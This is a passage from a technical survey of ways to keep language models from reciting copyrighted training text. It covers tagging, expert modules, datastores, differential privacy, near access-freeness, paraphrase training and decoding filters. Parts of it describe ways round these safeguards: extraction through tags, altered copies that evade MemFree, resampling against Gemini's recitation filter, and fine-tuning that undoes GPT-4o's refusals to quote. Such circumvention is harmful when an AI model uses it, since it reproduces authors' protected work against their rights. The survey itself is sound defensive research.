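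A developer could settle this fairly cheaply by inserting the same public-domain books into two training runs, tagged in one and untagged in the other. The developer would then measure extraction with the ban on and ask both models questions about the plots. No one appears to have published such a test on copyrighted or licensed text. The closest precedent is a tag for harmful text, which *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used to steer a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

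### Where the tag could fail

**Untagged copies** are probably the most serious problem. If the model memorizes a passage from a quotation or a pirated file that the developer failed to recognize, it will recite the passage without tags, so the ban blocks nothing and the compute-intensive check never starts. A developer could also search the training data for copies of each protected text and tag those, but short quotations and altered editions are as hard to find for tagging as for deduplication. Tagging would therefore protect an obscure licensed archive better than a widely copied bestseller.

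The model will also put tags in its own writing. If half of the fiction in the training data has tags, a well-calibrated model starting a new story would write a tag at the first break about half the time, and further tags would be more likely after that. The compute-intensive check would then run on half of all new stories, which falls far short of the promised saving of 90% or more. The probability of the tag cannot separate these false alarms from real recitation. Fine-tuning might reduce them, but it might also teach the model to recite without tags, which would be worse.

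Banning the tag avoids the work of checking but may lower the quality of the writing. In conditional training, a tag steers the model towards one kind of text and away from another, so if most well-edited prose in the training data has a copyright tag, a ban steers the model away from well-edited prose. The strength of this effect is unknown, but labels can have a large effect. When Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia website in front of common-sense questions, their model got 60.9% right. With the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, the same model got 53.6%.

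None of this protects a model whose weights are public, because the ban is a setting in the software that runs the model, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave it off. The tags might even help someone extract a book. They could put a tag after every sentence of the prompt to match the exact format in which the model learned the text, then delete the tags from the output. A goldfish mask can't be turned off this way, because it leaves gaps in what the model learned.

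### Knowing what to tag

Tagging licensed text requires the developer to know which texts are protected. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, tried to sort training data by licence. They accepted text in the public domain, code under permissive software licences, and text such as Wikipedia that anyone may reuse with credit. They assumed everything else was restricted, including web pages with no clear licence. They warn that their collection is not safe everywhere, because some books that are out of copyright in the United States are still protected in other countries.

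A developer who tagged text by the same cautious rule would tag most of the web. The tag would then mean little more than "ordinary writing", and a ban would push the model towards the untagged text. Min and colleagues left out text requiring credit from the set they used for their main experiments, and 59% of the tokens in that set were code and 27% were legal documents.

Tagging only text known to be protected would keep the tag meaningful but leave more protected text untagged. Software can help sort the text. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes an Italian model family, combined several signals into a score for how likely each document was to contain copyrighted material, and removed documents with high scores. The same kind of score could decide where to put tags. Its mistakes would matter more in tagging, however, because the model would process a protected document that the score missed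 in the same way as text it was allowed to reproduce.

Licensed text is easier to tag. A developer that has bought access to a newspaper's archive knows exactly which files it received and on what terms, so it can tag them all. The articles may still be on other websites, but the main copy would have the right tag.

### Separate modules for separate owners

A developer can give protected text its own weights instead of marking it within a single set. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) does this with a mixture of experts, a design in which some layers contain several parallel blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router chooses which of them process each token.

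The developer trains a public model on unrestricted text. Each data owner adds one expert to a copy of this model and trains it on their private data while the public weights stay fixed. Since every expert learns to work alongside the same public model, the developer can later combine the experts without anyone pooling the data. The router identifies each expert by a list of numbers that represents the kind of text it was trained on. Deleting an expert and its entry in the router removes everything the model learned from that owner's dataset.

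Shi and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter public model and added seven experts for subjects such as news, fiction, mathematics and code. The average score across their tests rose from 42.4 to 52.4. The paper describes the gain as 41%, but these averages correspond to 24%. When they removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but barely changed on other tasks.

They also measured copying by giving the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and generating ten 256-token continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

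| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, never trained on the mathematics data | 0.1% |
| Combined model, with the mathematics expert | 0.7% |
| Model trained further on the mathematics data alone | 1.6% |

The combined model copied less than half as often as the one trained on mathematics alone, but still several times as often as the public model. The model can therefore still quote while an expert is in use, and removing the expert removes the content along with the wording. This suits a publisher whose licence has expired, but does not help a developer who wants to keep using an archive without quoting it.

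The guarantee also covers only the copy in the expert's own training data. Shi and colleagues mostly simulated private datasets with public ones. For example, they used a classifier to separate news from other web pages, and any articles it missed stayed in the public model's training data. Running several experts also takes more computation. A later version with three experts used 2.5 times as much per token as an ordinary model from the same starting point.

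*Memorization Sinks* (2025) attempts a finer division, closer to keeping a text's knowledge without its wording. During training, all texts share most of the model's neurons, the small units that make up its layers, but some neurons are reserved for memorizing particular texts. The developer then switches the reserved neurons off. In a test on simple children's stories, the resulting model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. On stories seen many times in training, the ordinary model had a loss (prediction error) near zero, while the model without its reserved neurons had about two-thirds the loss of a model that had not memorized those stories. Some of the wording evidently remained in the shared neurons, and it is unclear whether the result would hold for novels and large models.

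### A datastore that the model only consults

Min and colleagues built SILO, a system that keeps protected text out of the model's weights. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model only on text they considered free to use and put everything else in a datastore, a collection that the system searches while the model writes.

For every token in the protected text, the datastore holds that token together with a list of numbers representing the words before it. When the model is about to predict a token, the software represents the current text in the same way, finds the closest entries in the datastore and looks at which tokens came next there. It then mixes the two predictions:

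P(token) = λ × P(token, from the model) + (1 − λ) × P(token, from the datastore)

λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the model's own prediction gets. Deleting a book from the datastore immediately ends its influence, and the software can report which entries contributed to each word.

Min and colleagues compared SILO with a Pythia model of similar size trained mostly on restricted text. They measured perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty as an equivalent number of equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

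| Text to predict | SILO without datastore | SILO with datastore | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of eight kinds of text | 19.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

On average, the datastore closed about 90% of the gap. It helped least with books, the texts over which authors are most likely to sue, where it closed only 28%. Min and colleagues also built a separate datastore for each kind of text, which is easier than searching one large collection. Performance improved steadily as the datastores grew, but the system became slower, and even the ordinary version was considerably slower than a model alone.

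The researchers simulated an author's withdrawal by testing how well SILO predicted each Harry Potter book with and without the other six in its datastore. Its average perplexity was 12.9 with them and 16.5 without them, close to the 17.4 of the model with no datastore. Removing the books took away most of what the system had gained from the series, including its knowledge of names and places such as Azkaban. The book being predicted was never in the datastore, so the test does not measure copying.

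Min and colleagues acknowledge that text can be copied from the datastore. If a user enters a passage from a stored book, the closest entry may be that same passage, which then supplies the next word of the original. Repeating the search could produce a quotation of any length. But unlike a model that has stored the book in its weights, the software has a record of where each prediction came from, so it could be set to follow the same source for no more than a few words in a row.

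## Methods with a mathematical limit on copying

Differential privacy and near access-freeness are two definitions from computer science that allow a developer to prove an upper limit on the chance of copying. With a goldfish-trained or tagged model, developers can only test whether it recites its training text, and a test may miss a prompt that would make it do so.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, compares training on a dataset with training on the same dataset minus one document. If the two are about equally likely to produce any given model, the document had little influence, and nobody can extract much of it. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any datasets D and D′ that differ by one document and any set S of possible models:

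Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. It limits how much more likely one document can make any result: about 1.1 times at ε = 0.1 and 7.4 times at ε = 2. δ (delta) is a tiny extra allowance. The same limit covers anything people later do with the model, including any number of prompts. Suppose someone has a one-in-a-billion chance of getting a certain page from a model that never saw it. At ε = 2, training on that page can raise the chance to about 7.4 in a billion at most.

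The usual way to train like this is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. In ordinary training, the software computes a gradient for each passage, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust the weights to predict that passage better. It then averages the gradients of a whole batch. DP-SGD adds two steps:

1. **Clipping.** If a passage's gradient is longer than a fixed length C, the software shrinks it to C.
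2. **Noise.** The software adds random numbers, with a standard deviation of σ × C, to the sum of the clipped gradients before it updates the weights.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model trained this way, with σ = 0.61 and about 518,000 passages per batch. The noise is therefore similar in size to the most that one passage can contribute, but very small compared with a change that hundreds of thousands of passages support. The model can learn grammar and common facts, while the noise largely hides a sentence that occurs once. The privacy budget covers the whole training run, including repeated passes over the data.

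### How repetition weakens the guarantee

The definition protects one document at a time. If a dataset contains m copies of a passage, the factor e^ε applies m times and becomes e^(mε). The table uses VaultGemma's budget (ε = 2, δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰) and the same one-in-a-billion starting chance.

| Copies in the data | Factor | Upper limit on the chance of copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.5 in a billion |
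| 3 | 403 | 1 in 2.4 million |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 0.12% |
| 10 | 485 million | 49% |
| 11 | 3.6 billion | none |

These are worst cases, and actual copying may be far rarer. But VaultGemma's developers sampled some documents up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. Their guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, not whole documents, and it treats each copy as a separate item, so repetition weakens the protection. Quotations of a book on other websites weaken it in the same way, so differential privacy depends on thorough deduplication too.

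### VaultGemma

VaultGemma has 1 billion parameters and was trained on the same 13-trillion-token dataset as Google's earlier Gemma 2. Sinha and colleagues ran the standard extraction test on about a million training passages and found no copies, either exact or with up to 10% of the text changed. Every ordinary Gemma model they compared it with had memorized some passages.

The model is much less capable than an ordinary one of its size, and closer to GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

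| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. Still, the largest drop is in general knowledge, which a developer would most want to keep.

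Nobody appears to have released a language model larger than VaultGemma that was trained with differential privacy from the start. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) still used VaultGemma as their example in September 2026, in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning takes less compute, and *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) does this for a code-completion model, but it doesn't protect anything the model memorized in pretraining.

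### What private training does to knowledge

Ramesh and colleagues tested whether a model can still learn the content of texts under differential privacy. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles written after its pretraining data was collected, including 124 on AI and 231 on science. They then gave the model each article's title, had it write the article, and used a program to check its claims against the original.

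| Model | Correct claims, AI articles | Correct claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Private training lost more than half of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning, and all of it on the AI articles at ε = 8. These differences are only a few points, and the program's judgments often differed from people's. But human raters also found the private model less accurate, with an average accuracy score of 0.43 among the better articles, compared with 0.51 for the ordinary model.

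This is probably because the noise makes the model less certain, so it spreads its probability over more tokens, including wrong ones. In the earlier calculation about recitation, a small loss of certainty stopped long quotations but left short facts mostly intact. Differential privacy is less selective because it limits everything the model learns from a document, both wording and content. Ramesh and colleagues found that a privately trained model learned a fact only after it had recurred several times, and that repetition was not enough under strict privacy budgets.

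Paraphrasing might help. Ten differently worded versions of a text would count as ten documents, so the facts would recur while most of the exact wording would not. The developer would then benefit from these methods' weakness to repetition, but this would need testing.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a looser requirement that applies to a model's output and not to its weights. For each protected work C, the developer chooses a "safe" model that had no access to C during training. The model that people use, p, is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, output y and work C:

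p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

With k = 10, for example, no output can be more than 1,024 times as likely as it would be from the safe model. In the earlier test on new novels, the most likely 50-token passage from one book had a probability of about one in ten quadrillion, so its limit would be about one in ten trillion. The same factor applies to the combined probability of all near-verbatim copies, so a model can't avoid the limit by changing a few words.

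Vyas and colleagues build such a model without adding noise:

1. Split the training data into two parts so that no protected work is in both.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. For every possible output, take the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then scale the results up so that they sum to one.

p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z(x)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the two models, and Z is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smaller of the two probabilities they assign to each output. Each work is missing from at least one part of the training data, so the model trained on that part serves as the work's safe model. k is at most log₂(1/Z).

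The example below adapts one from the paper. Each model has memorized a different protected story and recites it half the time when asked for a story about a cat.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller value | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected story A | 50% | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 2 in a billion |
| Protected story B | 1 in a billion | 50% | 1 in a billion | 2 in a billion |
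| A new story | 30% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Another new story | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

The smaller values add up to about 0.5, so k is 1 and no output is more than twice as likely as it was under either model. Both memorized stories practically disappear from the output, although each is still in one model's weights. The method therefore suits a service that controls access to its models, since anyone with the weights could run model 1 alone.

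Repeated text is a problem here too. If a work may appear in up to m documents, the developer must split the training data into m + 1 parts to be sure that one of them lacks it. A poem on 100 websites would require 101 models, each trained on about 1% of the data, unless the developer can find all the copies and put them in the same part.

### CP-Fuse and Anchored Decoding

There are too many possible texts to compare the two models' probabilities for each one, so Vyas and colleagues suggested combining the models one token at a time. But this method ignores the probabilities each model gave to the earlier tokens. If one model has memorized a passage, the high probability it gives to each of its tokens can keep the output on that passage.

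CP-Fuse, which Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) present in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, tracks the probability that each of two models assigns to the text written so far. When one model's probability is much higher than the other's, CP-Fuse gives that model less weight for the next token. If one model starts reciting a passage, the model that hasn't memorized it therefore gains weight. The method approximates near access-freeness but doesn't guarantee a fixed k.

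Abad and colleagues tested the method on 7-billion-parameter models, each deliberately overtrained with 50 passes over 3,000 examples. The table gives the average length, in characters, of exact matches in the worst 5% of outputs.

| Text | Overtrained model | Token-by-token combination | CP-Fuse | Model that never saw the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics abstracts | 1,398 | 342 | 56 | 42 |
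| Short stories | 1,316 | 37 | 28 | 26 |
| Python code | 1,470 | 273 | 70 | 43 |

CP-Fuse reduced copying almost to the level of a model that had never seen the text. Its stories were as fluent as the overtrained models' and its code passed about as many tests. Giving it longer openings of the memorized stories barely increased exact copying. Applying it to models trained with the goldfish loss shortened the matches in stories from 85 characters to 21. But the researchers had made sure no example was in both halves of the data, which is much harder with real books. They also didn't test whether the combined model still knew what the texts said.

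That gap is serious because the method can suppress facts as well as wording. If only one of the two models was trained on a novel, the other will assign the hero's address as low a probability as the novel's exact sentences. Knowledge survives reliably only if both halves of the data contain it.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) pairs a powerful model with a small one trained only on openly licensed text, which avoids splitting the data. At each token, the method stays as close to the powerful model as it can within a budget for departing from the small one. Unspent budget carries over to later tokens, and the budget starts smaller if the prompt looks memorized.

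With Llama 3.1 70B and a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model, the method removed at least 75% of the excess copying from 16 novels and slowed the system by a factor of only about 1.1. At that level of protection, 53% of the claims in the biographies it generated were correct, compared with 20% for CP-Fuse and 9% for the small model alone. CP-Fuse was at a disadvantage because it is designed for two equally capable models.

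The formal guarantee is less impressive than these results. Forcing a particular token uses budget equal to the negative logarithm of the small model's probability for that token, which averages roughly 3 for ordinary prose. He and colleagues tried budgets from 0.1 to 20 per token, and the guarantee would permit unlimited recitation at the larger ones.

### Ways around the limit

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still reveal its training data. The requirement limits each answer separately, so small leaks can add up. Cohen describes a model that answers every prompt with a coin toss, slightly biased toward the value of one bit of the training data. With k = 0.1, the coin can land on the correct side 53.6% of the time. After about 1,000 tosses, the more common side is correct with roughly 99% probability, and a user can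 recover the whole dataset by repeating this for every bit.

The two-model construction can also fail on a single prompt. Suppose that model 1 in the example always recites story A when asked for its plot. For every other output, the smaller of the two models' probabilities is then zero, so scaling the values to sum to 100% raises story A's probability from one in a billion to 100%. The theorem still holds, because k depends on the prompt and has risen to about 30 bits. However, this failure requires nearly all of model 1's probability to be on the copied story. If model 1 gave a 0.1% probability to new stories that model 2 might also write, the chance of copying would fall to about one in a million.

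Cohen's models are artificial, but an experiment by Xiang Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They repeatedly prompted an image generator with a picture's original caption and kept the closest result, which raised the rate of copying from 0.4% to 13.6%. But Cohen notes that the original proof doesn't cover their modified version of the protection algorithm.

### Whether copyright can be reduced to privacy

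Even a guarantee without such gaps might limit the wrong thing. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, argue that both definitions are too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. They are too strict because they limit all influence from a protected work, while copyright law lets anyone use ideas and facts and permits some copying of expression, for example in parody. One court treated an author's theories about the gangster John Dillinger as facts and so allowed the broadcaster CBS to use them.

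The definitions are too lenient because protected expression can reach a model through other works. Andy Warhol made a series of portraits from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince. A model trained on those portraits could reproduce what was original in the photograph without having been trained on the photograph. Removing only the photograph from the training data would therefore not produce a safe model.

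Near access-freeness lets the developer choose the safe models. Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that the final model could rarely write a lawful parody of a book, even if the developer chose a safe model that had learned the book's ideas but not its wording. The final model must stay close to the safe models for all works, including those that have learned nothing about this book, and these would give the parody a low probability. The researchers would rather use such mathematics to help courts measure how original each element of a work is than to decide automatically what infringes.

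Cohen agrees that no formula can replace copyright law, but calls the idea of reducing copyright to privacy a straw man. The aim is to find conditions that are sufficient to prevent copying, even if they also block some lawful output. On this view, a useful guarantee may be stricter than necessary, which leaves room for improvement, but it cannot be too lenient, so it must address both copies and derived works.

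### Cohen's clean-room definition

Cohen's alternative takes its name from clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description without seeing the original. It compares what a user produces with the real model to what the same user would produce in a "clean room", with a model trained without a given work or anything derived from it. A user is "blameless" if their chance of producing something substantially similar to the work in the clean room is at most β. A training method passes if every blameless user's chance of copying any protected work with the real model is at most κ. The limit applies to a user's whole series of prompts, so it also covers copying that builds up through many small leaks.

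Cohen proves that differential privacy meets this definition if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item in it derives from any protected work. For a dataset that draws on N protected works, the limit is:

κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion. With ε = 5, 200,000 works and a negligible δ, a β of one in a billion limits the risk of copying to about 3%. At one in a million, the formula gives a limit above 100%, which offers no protection. The formula is pessimistic, though, because it adds up the risk from every work, including those unrelated to what the user is writing.

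Cohen thinks that building a golden dataset large enough for pretraining is hopeless, but that one with tens of thousands of items, enough for fine-tuning, is feasible, though expensive. Nobody can check whether a user is blameless either, so Cohen suggests a simpler rule for deciding who pays when copying occurs. The provider pays if the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts could determine by examining the data.

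## Stopping a trained model from quoting

A developer whose model has already memorized a text may not be able to afford to retrain the model from scratch. It is cheaper to leave the text in the weights and make the model less likely to output it, either through a short round of further training or with software that changes how words are selected from the finished model's predictions. Neither method removes the text, so someone else may be able to get the model to output it again.

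### Training a model to prefer a paraphrase

Developers commonly use preference training to turn a base model into an assistant. They show the model pairs of texts and adjust the weights so that the better text of each pair gains probability relative to the worse one. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, applied this to recitation. The worse text is a passage that the model has memorized, and the better text is a paraphrase of it. The procedure has four steps:

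1. Give the model the first 64 tokens of each of a million web documents and compare the next 32 tokens it writes with the original.
2. Keep the 16,000 passages that it reproduces most closely.
3. Have a larger model paraphrase each one.
4. Train the model on the pairs with this loss:

Loss(θ) = −log σ(β × [log(P(y; θ) / P(y; θ₀)) − log(P(x; θ) / P(x; θ₀))])

Here x is the memorized passage, y is its paraphrase, and θ₀ are the weights before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling factor. The loss falls if the paraphrase becomes more probable or the memorized passage becomes less probable.

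Chen and colleagues counted a test passage as copied if the model's continuation had a Rouge-L score above 0.5. For the base model Llama 3.1 8B, ParaPO lowered the share of copied book passages from 15.6% to 1.6%, and of web passages from 33.4% to 21.6%. None of these passages were in the training pairs, so the reduction in copying extended beyond the text used in training.

Accidental copying fell less. The researchers asked the model for stories, poems and speeches, then searched a large public dataset for the 11-grams (runs of 11 consecutive words or tokens) in its output. The share found there fell from 17.3% to 12.9%. Unlearning the book passages stopped the model from copying them but left that share almost unchanged.

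The contrast between memorized and new wording seems to matter. The model still copied 12.6% of the book passages when the pairs were made from random web passages, and 11.8% after ordinary further training on the paraphrases alone. After ParaPO, 5-gram matches in the stories stayed about as common, and only longer matches became rarer. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model departs from a memorized passage only after writing a long stretch of it.

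The method also suppressed quotations that users want. When asked for the opening of a well-known public-domain book or poem, the original model got it mostly right 26.5% of the time, and the ParaPO model 1.5% of the time. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics fell by three to five points. The researchers did not ask questions about the books' content, so the experiment does not show how much of it the model kept.

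Chen and colleagues added a switch so that the model could still quote when quotation was wanted. Some training pairs began with the instruction "Copying: No" and favoured the paraphrase, while others began with "Copying: Yes" and favoured the original. The switch resembles the copyright tag, except that the model learns it after pretraining. They tested it on Tulu 3 8B, an assistant built from the same Llama model, and mixed in ordinary preference data to protect its other abilities.

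| Version of Tulu 3 8B | Web passages copied | Matching 11-grams in creative writing | Quotations recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19.9% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| Told not to copy, without extra training | 16.0% | 8.4% | 17.3% |
| ParaPO without a switch | 15.7% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| ParaPO, switch set to "No" | 7.6% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| ParaPO, switch set to "Yes" | 16.1% | 8.6% | 27.5% |

The switch works, but with it set to "No", the assistant's score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 32.8 to 23.9. The last row shows that the model still retained the quotations, since changing one word in its instructions brought nearly all of them back. Chen and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and larger models memorize more.

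### Blocking phrases from the training data

A service can also check a model's text as the model writes it. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Choquette and colleagues, 2022) introduces MemFree, a system that uses an index of every n-gram in the training data. Before adding a token, MemFree checks whether it would complete an n-gram in the index. If so, MemFree rules that token out and picks another.

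The index is a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at zero. To store an n-gram, the software runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to one. To look up an n-gram, it runs the same functions and checks whether the bits at those positions are all one. A stored n-gram always passes this check, so the filter never misses an exact copy. An n-gram that was never stored sometimes passes by chance, but with ten bits per entry and seven hash functions this happens less than 1% of the time. At ten bits per entry, an index of a trillion n-grams would take up about 1.25 terabytes.

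The filter can miss a copy that has small changes. Suppose it blocks 10-grams and the model is reciting a novel. After nine tokens of the original, it blocks the tenth, and the model writes a synonym. The index has no 10-gram containing that synonym, so the model can return to the novel for another nine tokens. An output that continued like this would have a Rouge-L score of 0.9, and most readers would call it a copy.

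Ippolito and colleagues found that models produce lightly altered copies that get past the filter, and that slight changes to the style of a prompt help elicit them. In the later version of their paper, *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, they therefore call definitions of memorization based on exact matches too restrictive. A developer could break up more of these copies by indexing shorter n-grams, but the filter would then also block titles, legal formulas and ordinary expressions.

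### Swapping the small words

TokenSwap, which Prashant, Ponkshe and Salimi (2025), in *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLMs*, propose, needs no access to the training data. It relies on the fact that very small models memorize almost nothing but can still write grammatical English. The software runs a model with fewer than 100 million parameters beside the main one. For 110 common words such as "the" and "in", it uses the small model's probabilities:

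P(word) = α × P(word, from the small model), for the 110 common words

P(word) = P(word, from the main model), for all others

The factor α is the main model's total probability for the 110 common words divided by the small model's total for the same words, so the group's total probability stays the same as before.

Suppose the main model has memorized "the old cat slept on the warm stone step". After "slept", it gives "on" a probability of 95% and the other common words 1% in total. Of the probability that the small model gives to common words, 40% goes to "in" and 25% to "on". TokenSwap divides the main model's combined 96% in those proportions, so "in" gets 38% and "on" gets 24%. Software that always picks the most likely word will now write "in", and the main model then has to continue a sentence it has not memorized.

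These words make up about 23% of ordinary text, so a long passage has many points where a recitation can break off. Prashant and colleagues prove that the chance of an exact copy falls exponentially with length, assuming the swaps act independently. As with the goldfish loss, this limit does not cover a model that writes one wrong word and then returns to the original.

The researchers compared the two methods directly, using Hans and colleagues' 1.1-billion-parameter models and the Wikipedia passages repeated in their training data.

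| Model | Exact copies | Characters before the first difference | Rouge-L | Loss (prediction error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.8% | 73.9 | 0.38 | 3.435 |
| Goldfish, 1 in 3 tokens masked | 0% | 12.7 | 0.23 | 3.541 |
| Goldfish, 1 in 4 masked | 0% | 14.7 | 0.23 | 3.495 |
| Goldfish, 1 in 32 masked | 2.6% | 58.1 | 0.35 | 3.441 |
| Ordinary, with TokenSwap | 0.1% | 12.4 | 0.22 | 3.443 |

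TokenSwap matched the heaviest goldfish mask without retraining, and the model's predictions were nearly as good as before. But anyone who downloads the model can leave TokenSwap off, as they can with the ban on the copyright tag.

Pythia 6.9B was known to recite the 184 passages used in one test. TokenSwap cut the share it copied exactly from 65.2% to 6.0%. The average Rouge-L score fell from 0.80 to 0.38, so the outputs differed from the originals by more than a few words. CP-Fuse, which combines two large models, still copied 29.3% of the passages exactly, probably because its two models had trained on much of the same text. Another experiment confirms how much the method depends on separate training data. CP-Fuse produced no exact copies when its two models had no stories in common, but 49% of its outputs were exact copies when 500 of each model's 1,500 stories were shared.

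TokenSwap's choice of words is promising for a developer who wants a model to keep a text's content, because names, dates and most other words that carry facts keep the main model's probabilities. Prashant and colleagues did not test this by asking the model questions about the memorized texts. Scores hardly changed on their multiple-choice tests of reasoning and common sense, but such tests involve little writing and so few of the swapped words. Computer code would need a different word list.

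### Steering the model's internal state

Activation steering changes the numbers that a model computes as it writes and leaves its weights alone. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, use it only at points where the model seems to be reciting. To find these points, they compare the model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the same texts:

ω = log P(token, from the model) − log P(token, from the reference)

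In the sentence "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models predict "is", so ω is close to zero there. Only a model that has memorized the number predicts the digits, so their ω is high. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the top tenth of positions accounted for 30% to 89% of the total positive difference.

From the high-ω positions, the researchers calculate two directions in the model's internal state, h, which is a list of numbers at one chosen layer. The first, u, serves to detect recitation. The second, v, is a direction in which a shift makes the memorized token less likely. While the model writes, the software applies this rule at every token:

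h′ = h − β × (u · h) × v, if |u · h| > ε; otherwise h′ = h

Here β sets the strength of the correction, and ε sets the threshold for applying it. The reference model is no longer needed at this stage, so steering adds very little computation.

Steering suppressed recitation but made the model considerably worse at predicting other text. The share of test passages that Pythia 6.9B recited fell from 89.3% to 7.0%, but its perplexity on other text rose from 19.5 to 29.2. This was higher than the 21.8 of the ordinary Pythia 2.8B, which has fewer than half as many parameters.

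A more cautious rule makes a correction only when the signal passes the threshold at two tokens in a row. Zhang and colleagues tried both rules on Qwen2.5 7B after fine-tuning it on healthcare texts, 91% of which it recited. The original rule cut recitation to 3% but raised perplexity from 1.1 to 20.9. The cautious rule raised perplexity only to 1.8 but left recitation at 60%.

The phone number example suggests that steering may also interfere with the words that matter most to a text's content, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep that content. Steering acts where the model has learned something that the reference has not, and in a novel those places would include the names and events that a reader might ask about. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a high ω at a single position can reflect legitimate learning. TokenSwap instead interferes with the words that matter least to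 the content.

### Filters and refusals in commercial products

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) lists the safeguards that AI companies use against copying, including filters on users' requests, training the model to refuse, standing instructions not to imitate living artists, and filters on the output.

Google documents an output filter for its Gemini models. Google Cloud's reference pages list "RECITATION" as one reason a model may stop writing, separate from "SAFETY". In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, on Google's support forum, a developer named Halas quotes the company's explanation that the filter stops output that may violate copyright. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a blocked response came back without text but with the title of the matching book and the position of the match. They infer that Google keeps copies of these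 books to check against, though a searchable index might be enough.

The filter cannot take into account who owns a text. When Halas asked Gemini to translate pages from a personal website, the filter blocked the output and cited that website as the source. Someone replied on the forum that nobody can bypass the filter, but that more random sampling may help. Another user, Martin_Phee, in *RECITATION just started out the blue*, had processed 24,000 public documents from the US Food and Drug Administration when the filter began to block many of the requests. In *finishReason*, the developer of a legal assistant complains that the filter cuts off answers about contracts and court reports that users have uploaded themselves. These are individual complaints and give no error rate, but they show that a filter that reacts only to matching words can block text the user may have every right to quote.

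Refusals work well against simple requests. When Liu and colleagues gave the ordinary GPT-4o detailed summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books and asked it to write out the passages, it kept to the plot but used its own words. Its longest exact match with any of the books was 26 words. More determined users have extracted more text, as in the experiment that recovered whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

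### Fine-tuning brings the text back

Many companies let customers change their models' weights by fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues used this to test whether a model that refuses to quote a book still contains it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, all since superseded, to turn a plot summary into a full passage in an author's style, as a commercial writing assistant might. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books outside the fine-tuning data and collected 100 outputs for each passage.

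Their main measure is coverage, the share of a book's words that fall in a run of at least five words matching any of the outputs. They first removed phrases already in the prompt. Coverage averaged 7.4% for the ordinary GPT-4o. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels, the three models averaged 48.5% on 51 books by other authors, with the highest results between 85 and 92%. When the researchers fine-tuned and tested the models on the same author, the average was 35.2%.

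Most of this coverage comes from short matches.

| Length of the match | Share of covered words, fine-tuned on Murakami and tested on other authors | Share of covered words, fine-tuned and tested on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

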